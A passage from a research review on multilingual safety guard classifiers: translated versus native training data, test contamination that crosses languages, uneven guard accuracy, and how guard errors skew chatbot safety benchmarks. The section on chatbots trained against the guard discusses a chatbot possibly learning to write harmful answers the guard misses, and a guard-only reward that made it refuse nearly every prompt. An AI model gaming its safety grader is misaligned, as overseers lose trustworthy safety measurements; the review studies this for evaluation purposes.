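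The type of task matters too. On XQuAD, a translated test where the model has to write an answer rather than choose one, the smaller model gave exactly the right answer 34.9% of the time with native data and 22% to 25% of the time with translations. A guard chooses from a short list of labels, so its task is probably closer to multiple choice, where Chen and colleagues found that translated tests usually showed little difference between the two kinds of data.

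To find out why native data helped, they also translated the native Chinese examples into English and back, then compared them with examples translated once from English. Models trained on the round-trip data scored higher on CMMLU in all ten comparisons, even though that data had been translated twice. The content of the examples therefore seems to have mattered more than clumsy wording. For guards, this suggests that examples of German scams might be more valuable as training data than perfectly natural German.

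But the advantage of native data also depended on the training settings. When the team made the smaller model change much more slowly during training, it scored between 71.9 and 72.0 on CMMLU with all three kinds of data. Neither team tested guard classifiers, so the size of any similar effect on them is unknown.

### Test items that return in another language

The usual check for test items in the training data looks for matching runs of words. If a developer trains a guard on a Thai translation of an English test, the check finds nothing, because the two versions have almost no words in common.

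*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) further trained models with about 7 billion parameters on translated versions of multiple-choice tests to see whether this helped their scores. According to the summary in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), such training can improve scores on the English originals without being caught by the usual contamination detectors. The experiments covered one test and one language at a time, so they don't show how strong the effect is in an ordinary mixture of training data.

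Guard developers can avoid this by translating their non-English training data into English before searching it. They could also search for sentences with similar representations instead of identical words. For people who can't search the training data, the 2026 paper proposes giving a model the same test in several languages and looking for a pattern in the scores that suggests prior exposure.

Rewording the test is another way to check for memorization, but it may miss some cases. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on data containing up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores jumped at around 100 copies. When the team reworded the problems but kept the numbers, the models solved almost none of them, so they had memorized the text and learned no mathematics.

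The translation experiments suggest that rewording is a less reliable check than this makes it look. A translation is an extreme form of rewording, and it still helped. The models in those experiments were at least 20 times larger and only had to choose an answer, not write out a solution. A guard's task is closer to choosing an answer. If a guard's score falls after rewording, memorization is a plausible reason, but a steady score doesn't rule it out.

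### Old prompts and new ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,300 English prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones. All nine guards for which Young reports this comparison did worse on the new prompts.

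But accuracy exaggerates some of the gaps. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guard that passes nearly everything scores much higher on the public set even if it misses the same share of harmful prompts in both. The last two columns, calculated from Young's totals, correct for this. They are ranges because Young doesn't report the results for the 10 harmless new prompts separately.

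| Guard (billions of parameters) | Public: accuracy | New: accuracy | Gap in points | Public: harmful prompts caught | New: harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma (9) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
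| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma (2) | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard (7) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Qwen3Guard (8) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |

The 26-point gap for the larger Llama Guard 3 comes almost entirely from the harmless prompts. The model caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the public and new sets. Qwen3Guard did do worse on the new harmful prompts, catching only about a third of them compared with 90% of those in the public set.

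Young suggests that guards may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges the results can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the new prompts were harder. Young made their harmful purpose less explicit and may have favored styles that seemed likely to succeed. No guard caught much more than half of them. The three guards that did best on the public prompts come from three different developers, and all lost at least 30 points on the new ones. Training on the public prompts could explain these drops only if all three guards had done it, which is possible because the public collections are well known.

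The change in ranking is the best evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the results. Qwen3Guard ranked first on the public prompts but fell behind WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 on the new ones. If the new prompts were simply harder, the order should have stayed much the same. Still, with only 145 new prompts, each score has a margin of error of about eight points. The result may also depend on how the evaluation counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts, which would be especially common on less explicit prompts.

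Harder prompts probably account for most of the drop, and exposure to the public ones in training may have added to it. Testing Qwen3Guard on new prompts that are as explicit as the public ones would separate the two explanations. If it caught 90% of those as well, contamination would be an unlikely cause.

### When resemblance is not a problem

A test that resembles the training data can still give a fair estimate if both resemble what the guard will see in use. Suppose a company trains a guard on its customers' messages from January to June and tests it on a random sample from July, and the topics, style and policy stay the same through August. As long as no July message was in the training data, the score is a fair estimate of how well the guard will do in August.

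The same reasoning can justify translated tests. If a company machine-translates every message into English before filtering it, the test should use machine-translated English. PolyGuardPrompts is harder to defend on these grounds, because few people send a chatbot requests that one model wrote and another translated. Its 29,000 items are also about 1,700 items repeated in 17 languages, so they provide less evidence than 29,000 independent items would.

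There is also some evidence that translation quality has little influence on results. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of chatbots, not guards, on MultiJail in ten languages. They collected 1.9 million responses and modeled the chance of a safe one as:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

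- θ, the chatbot's general safety, and δ, its adjustment for the language
- β, the difficulty of the prompt in English
- γ, the general difficulty of the language
- τ, any extra difficulty that this prompt has in this language
- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones

The correlation between translation quality and τ was about −0.10. Squaring it gives 0.01, so translation quality accounts for about 1% of the variation in τ. On XSafety the correlation was −0.02.

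A few bad translations did matter. One turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up. Native speakers rated 945 translations, and the average τ was 0.58 for the 40 poor ones and 0.13 for the good ones. Because so few were poor, they had little effect on the overall correlation.

The 1% figure is a good reason not to attribute most of the differences between prompts on these two benchmarks to mistranslation. It is much weaker evidence about whether guards benefit from tests that resemble their training data. An accurate translation can still have the stiff wording of translated text. If that wording made every Thai prompt a little easier or harder, the effect would be included in γ, the general difficulty of Thai, and not in τ.

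## What happens when such a guard grades other models?

When a guard grades a chatbot, the guard's mistakes become part of the chatbot's safety score. Benchmark authors can detect these mistakes only by having people label some of the same answers, and some have done this much more carefully than others.

### How benchmark authors checked their graders

*LLMs Lost in Translation* uses Llama Guard 3 to grade answers to 75,000 prompts, 15,000 each in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. To check the guard, the researchers and some close colleagues labeled answers to a random sample of 100 prompts. The guard's verdicts had a macro F1 of 84% against these labels (macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe answers). The guard did well on safe answers but missed some unsafe ones, and the researchers advise caution about exact scores.

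This check used the right kind of text, real chatbot answers in their original language, but it was small. Most of the ten chatbots in the main comparison pass about 95% of the time or more. If 3% of the sampled answers were unsafe, 100 prompts in each of five languages would yield about 15 unsafe answers, or three per language, which is far too few to tell whether the guard's recall is lower in Italian than in English.

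In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) put 8,270 harmful prompts into Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties, including Egyptian and Moroccan. Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard graded the chatbots' Arabic answers without translation. The team compared the guards' verdicts with human labels and used the best grader for its main results.

One of the team's main measures is how much a chatbot's share of unsafe answers changes between Standard Arabic and a dialect. If the chatbot replies in Moroccan Arabic and the grader misses more unsafe answers there than in Standard Arabic, the measured share will fall even though the chatbot is no safer. The grader therefore has to be about equally accurate in every variety, not just accurate on average.

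Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, used two graders on answers to MultiJail prompts. One was Qwen3Guard and the other was Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose Google model that they gave Llama Guard 3's instructions. For 50 prompts per language, they had GPT-5 translate the answers into Korean, and people labeled the results. The last two columns show how many of Llama 3.1 8B's answers each grader called unsafe on the full benchmark:

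| Language | Qwen3Guard agreed with people | Gemma agreed with people | Unsafe according to Qwen3Guard | Unsafe according to Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 100% | 88% | 36.1% | 37.8% |
| Bengali | 86% | 80% | 36.6% | 42.8% |
| Telugu | 86% | 76% | 42.8% | 47.4% |
| Swahili | 70% | 64% | 14.7% | 55.9% |

Qwen3Guard rates Llama 3.1 safest in Swahili, the same language in which Gemma rates it most dangerous.

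The human check narrows the range a little. A grader that misjudges 30% of answers can misstate the overall unsafe rate by at most 30 percentage points, so Qwen3Guard's figure implies that at most 44.7% of the Swahili answers were unsafe. By the same reasoning, Gemma's implies at least 19.9%. With a range of about 20% to 45%, Swahili could be safer or less safe than Korean. The range should be wider still, because it treats error rates from 50 prompts as exact. Some of the apparent grading errors may also be GPT-5's translation errors, since the people labeling the Swahili answers read only a Korean translation.

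Some researchers grade models with a guard without reporting a check of its verdicts. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) machine-translated 313 harmful English prompts into seven languages and used Qwen3Guard to count the unsafe answers. It flagged 6 of Llama 3.2 1B's English answers and 179 of its Bengali ones. The main text doesn't compare these verdicts with human labels, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

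Their main claim, that editing a model's weights makes it safer, depends less on the grader. Qwen3Guard flagged 179 Bengali answers before the edit and 144 after it, a drop of about 20%. That relative drop is still correct if the guard misses the same share of harmful answers both times and raises few false alarms. Comparing two versions of a chatbot in one language is generally more reliable than comparing two languages.

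High agreement with human graders can also be misleading. *Minionese* (2026) reports that WildGuard agreed with people on 100% of a random sample. But WildGuard was trained on English safety data, and the Qwen team measured its F1 on PolyGuard's test answers at 74.5 in English and 44.4 in Arabic. The perfect agreement probably means that the sample contained few difficult answers, because almost any grader will agree with people when most answers are plain refusals.

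### A gap that comes from the grader

Meta has published internal figures that show how large the problem could be for Llama Guard 3. When judging answers, the guard has a recall of 0.931 and a false positive rate of 0.040 in English. In other languages the figures are 0.805 and 0.033. The share of answers it reports as unsafe is:

reported share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

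Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers in English and 1,000 in other languages, and 300 of each are unsafe:

| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers flagged | 279 | 242 |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 28 | 23 |
| Reported as unsafe | 307 (30.7%) | 265 (26.5%) |

The chatbot looks about four points safer outside English, although it behaves the same. This artificial gap grows as the share of unsafe answers rises. If 5% of answers were unsafe, the guard would flag 8.5% in English and 7.2% in other languages. If 60% were unsafe, it would flag 57.5% and 49.6%.

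Real differences between languages are often about this small. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which uses GPT-5.4-mini as its grader, compares chatbots' safety scores on English prompts with their scores on a larger set of prompts in four languages, including English. Among the 12 chatbots with room to vary, scores were on average 3 points lower on the larger set. Since a quarter of that set is English, the average drop in the other three languages must have been nearly 4 points.

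Llama Guard 3 could reverse such a difference. If 40% of a chatbot's English answers and 44% of its other answers were unsafe, a guard with Meta's error rates would flag 39.6% of the English answers and 37.3% of the others. Readers would conclude that the chatbot was safer outside English.

Larger gaps are harder to attribute to the guard's unequal recall across languages. *LLMs Lost in Translation* reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 45% of Llama 3.1's English answers to propaganda prompts but only 3.5% of its German ones. Most of that gap probably reflects a real difference in the answers, because for unequal recall alone to cause it, the guard's recall on propaganda in German would have to be less than a tenth of its recall in English. The paper also gives an example in which the chatbot wrote a fake news article about Donald Trump in English but refused in German.

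### Translated answers and answers written directly

Error rates like Meta's are useful only if they hold for the answers the benchmark collects. Meta doesn't say where the non-English answers in its test came from. The non-English answers in PolyGuardPrompts are translations, so a guard's accuracy there measures how well it recognizes harm first expressed in English.

The gap between languages can be large even on translated text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that misses 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi, although the Hindi answers are translations of the English ones.

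A chatbot that answers directly in Hindi may produce text that differs from translated English answers. It may mix in English, drift off the subject or repeat itself. It may also have less information to draw on in Hindi, so that its instructions for a crime are vague or wrong, and people will disagree about whether they are harmful. A translated test contains few of these problems because the original chatbot wrote fluent English and the translator kept the details. The guard could therefore miss more harm in direct answers than in translated ones, and raise more false alarms on garbled text.

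Precision also depends on the share of unsafe answers. In PolyGuardPrompts that share is 16.6%, so precision measured there won't hold for a chatbot that gives unsafe answers 2% or 60% of the time. Recall and the false positive rate transfer better if the answers are similar.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows that a difference between languages can rest on little evidence. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 flagged none of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 75 English prompts, but it flagged 35 of 375 answers (9.3%) across five other languages, including Swahili, Bengali, Tagalog and Yoruba. The comparison excludes copyright requests because they turned out to measure capability instead of safety.

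None of those four languages is among the eight that Meta lists for the larger Llama Guard 3. If every answer were harmless, a false positive rate of 9% would be enough to produce all 35 flags. The highest figure, 24% for one group of Yoruba prompts, is based on six answers that no Yoruba speaker had read, according to the paper. Native speakers could check these flags in an afternoon, but finding the unsafe answers that the guard missed would take longer.

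Human checks can have the same weakness as the guard's own tests. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), five annotators checked 1,956 of 65,200 answers and agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts more than 97% of the time. But the annotators, all proficient in English, read translations of the answers. If a translation softened an insult or repaired a garbled sentence, they couldn't have noticed.

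*IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, is a better example to follow. Eighteen bilingual annotators labeled 3,000 answers, balanced across languages, harm categories and chatbots. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), averaged 0.64. This is not directly comparable with the 97% figure, because kappa corrects for chance and the annotators chose from four labels, including "ambiguous".

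### Does a familiar prompt make a harmless answer look unsafe?

A guard usually needs to see the prompt to judge an answer. "Yes, that would work" is harmless after a question about cake and dangerous after one about explosives. But a guard that has learned to flag a particular prompt, or many like it, might react to the prompt and flag whatever follows. Chatbots would then get worse scores on well-known benchmarks than on new prompts. **This effect is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it for these guards.**

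Several older guards have no separate way of judging answers, so Kumar and colleagues tested them by giving them the request and answer together. DuoGuard, one of these guards, had an F1 of 62.6 on requests but only 38.0 on answers. Labeling every answer unsafe would have given 28.5. A guard that flags any text containing a harmful request would do badly in this way, although other weaknesses could produce the same score.

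PolyGuard does poorly on answers to XSTest, whose prompts include harmless questions that look dangerous. Qwen measured PolyGuard's F1 at 63.4 in English and 54.2 in Chinese, compared with 92.1 and 88.2 for the largest Qwen3Guard in strict mode. The published F1 doesn't separate false alarms from misses, but if PolyGuard caught 95% of the harmful English answers, about half of its flags were false alarms. PolyGuard judges the prompt and the answer in a single output, so its verdict on one could influence the other.

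Plain refusals rarely seem to trigger the problem, at least in languages the guard knows well. Llama Guard 3 rated about 99% of Gemma 2's answers to the harm-eliciting prompts in *LLMs Lost in Translation* safe. The risk is probably greater for harmless answers that discuss the prompt's subject, such as an explanation of why a drug is dangerous. It may also be greater in languages where the guard has learned to recognize translated prompts but can't reliably recognize refusals.

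### When one grader labeled the other's training data

Agreement between two graders is weak evidence that both are right if one learned from the other's labels, as PolyGuard did from those of Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o.

Suppose two graders are each wrong about 10% of answers. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of answers, and 1.2% of those shared verdicts are wrong. If half of each grader's errors are the same, they agree on 90%, but 5.6% of the shared verdicts are wrong. The overlap makes the graders look more reliable because they agree more often, but their shared verdicts are more than four times as likely to be wrong.

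PolyGuard's link to its labelers is well documented, but how much it raises their agreement is unknown.

Using more guards doesn't necessarily help. Abdelnasser and colleagues tested three, but Llama Guard 3 contributed to the training data of both Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard. The version of PolyGuard they used is also built on a Qwen model, as is Qwen3Guard. The study's human labels are therefore much more valuable than a majority vote of the three guards would have been.

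### When the chatbot trained against the guard

Developers also use guards to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning, a chatbot answers many prompts and learns to give the kinds of answers that get a high reward. If the reward comes from a guard, the chatbot may become safer, or it may learn to write harmful answers that the guard fails to flag. A benchmark that uses the same guard as its grader can't distinguish these outcomes.

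Qwen ran such an experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. It tried two rewards:

- **Guard only.** An answer earned 1 point if Qwen3Guard called both the answer and the reasoning before it safe, and otherwise nothing. "Controversial" counted as not safe.
- **Hybrid.** A second model scored each answer's helpfulness. Unsafe answers and refusals received low scores, with a heavier penalty for unsafe ones.

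The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. To avoid rewarding a chatbot for exploiting Qwen3Guard, the team used two other judges, WildGuard and the much larger chatbot Qwen3-235B. These are the results without written-out reasoning:

| Training | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Safe according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
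| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The guard-only reward produced an almost perfect safety score and hardly changed the chatbot's results on mathematics and science tests, but it made the chatbot refuse nearly every prompt in the safety test. The guard was correct to rate these refusals as safe. A benchmark would reveal the problem only if it also measured refusals of harmless requests.

The hybrid reward produced a chatbot that seldom refused, but its safety score depended on which model judged it. WildGuard classified 1.9% of the chatbot's answers as unsafe, while Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% as unsafe. WildGuard's score alone would make the chatbot look almost completely safe.

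The judges were further apart before the training (17.2 points) than afterward (11.6), so the difference reflects Qwen3-235B's stricter judging and is not evidence that the chatbot had learned to fool guards. It is plausible that the chatbot learned to exploit Qwen3Guard, but showing this would require that guard's verdicts on the test answers, which are missing from the published results, and human labels for the answers on which the judges disagreed. The test prompts were also in English, so the experiment did not test whether a chatbot could more easily exploit a guard in a language that the guard handles badly.

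### Judges that are related to the chatbot

Qwen3-235B isn't an independent judge, either. Qwen models labeled Qwen3Guard's training data, and the Qwen team lists a version of Qwen3-235B among them. The chatbot in the experiment belongs to the same family.

"Preference leakage" is the bias that can arise when a judge is related to the model it grades, for instance because one was trained on the other's text. The judge may then favor familiar wording or reasoning. The idea comes from comparisons where a judge picks the better of two answers, and it doesn't transfer directly to guards. Familiarity could make a guard too lenient with related models, but it could also help the guard notice harm in their answers. Qwen3Guard was trained partly on harmful answers that a Qwen model wrote for that purpose.

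The available evidence on whether guards favor related models is mixed. In Qwen's experiment, the related judge was the stricter one. Shin and Hwang's results suggest some favoritism. Averaged over four languages, Gemma classified 46.0% of Llama 3.1's answers as unsafe and Qwen3Guard classified 32.6% as unsafe, a difference of 13.4 points. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 41.4% and 22.2%, a difference of 19.2 points. Relative to Gemma, Qwen3Guard was therefore about six points more lenient with Qwen3 8B, its related model, than with Llama 3.1.

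That extra leniency appears in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili but not in Korean, the one language in which Qwen3Guard matched people every time. It may therefore depend more on how each chatbot writes in languages that the graders handle poorly, but two chatbots are too few to tell.

Liang and colleagues also used Qwen3Guard to grade both Llama and Qwen models. *LLMs Lost in Translation* acknowledges that its results may be distorted because its grader, Llama Guard 3, is built on Llama. Llama 3.1 came second among the ten chatbots in that paper's main comparison, behind Google's Gemma 2. Without verdicts from an unrelated grader for comparison, Llama 3.1's rank is not evidence that Llama Guard 3 was either biased or fair.

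### Checks that a benchmark author can run

Native speakers can write new prompts for a small part of the benchmark, without starting from English. No guard can have trained on these prompts, because they have never been public. The chatbots should answer them directly, and people should label the answers in the original language without seeing the guard's verdict. New prompts may also be harder than old ones, so the human labels are needed to tell whether a change in the score comes from the chatbot or the guard.

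A swap test can measure the effect of the prompt. The tester pairs a harmless answer, such as a list of the signs that a dog has eaten poison, first with a worried owner's question and then with a request for help poisoning a neighbor's dog. If the guard flags the list only under the second prompt, the prompt caused the false alarm. If flags rose from 4 to 24 across 200 such answers, the false positive rate would rise from 2% to 12%. Repeating the test with well-known prompts and equally explicit new ones would show whether familiarity adds to the effect.

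The author should also report recall and the false positive rate separately for each language and for translated answers versus ones that chatbots wrote directly. This takes more labeling than most benchmarks have done. With 100 unsafe answers and a recall of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points, and halving it takes 400 unsafe answers. A random sample from a safe chatbot contains few unsafe answers, so it helps to include more of the answers that a guard flagged and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. The sample must also include answers that the guard passed, because any unsafe answers it missed are among them.

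With these rates, the author can correct the reported score:

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example with Meta's figures, the 26.5% for other languages becomes (26.5 − 3.3) / (80.5 − 3.3), or 30%, and the artificial gap disappears. The correction works badly for a weak grader. If recall is 40% and the false positive rate is 20%, a one-point error in the reported share becomes a five-point error in the result.

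A second grader should differ from the first in both its labeler and its base model. PolyGuard and GPT-4o are a poor pair. Qwen3Guard and the Ministral version of PolyGuard are a better one, although both were trained partly on machine-translated text and may miss the same slang. People should label the answers the graders disagree on, plus a random sample of those they agree on. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) uses the human label when a model and a person disagree.
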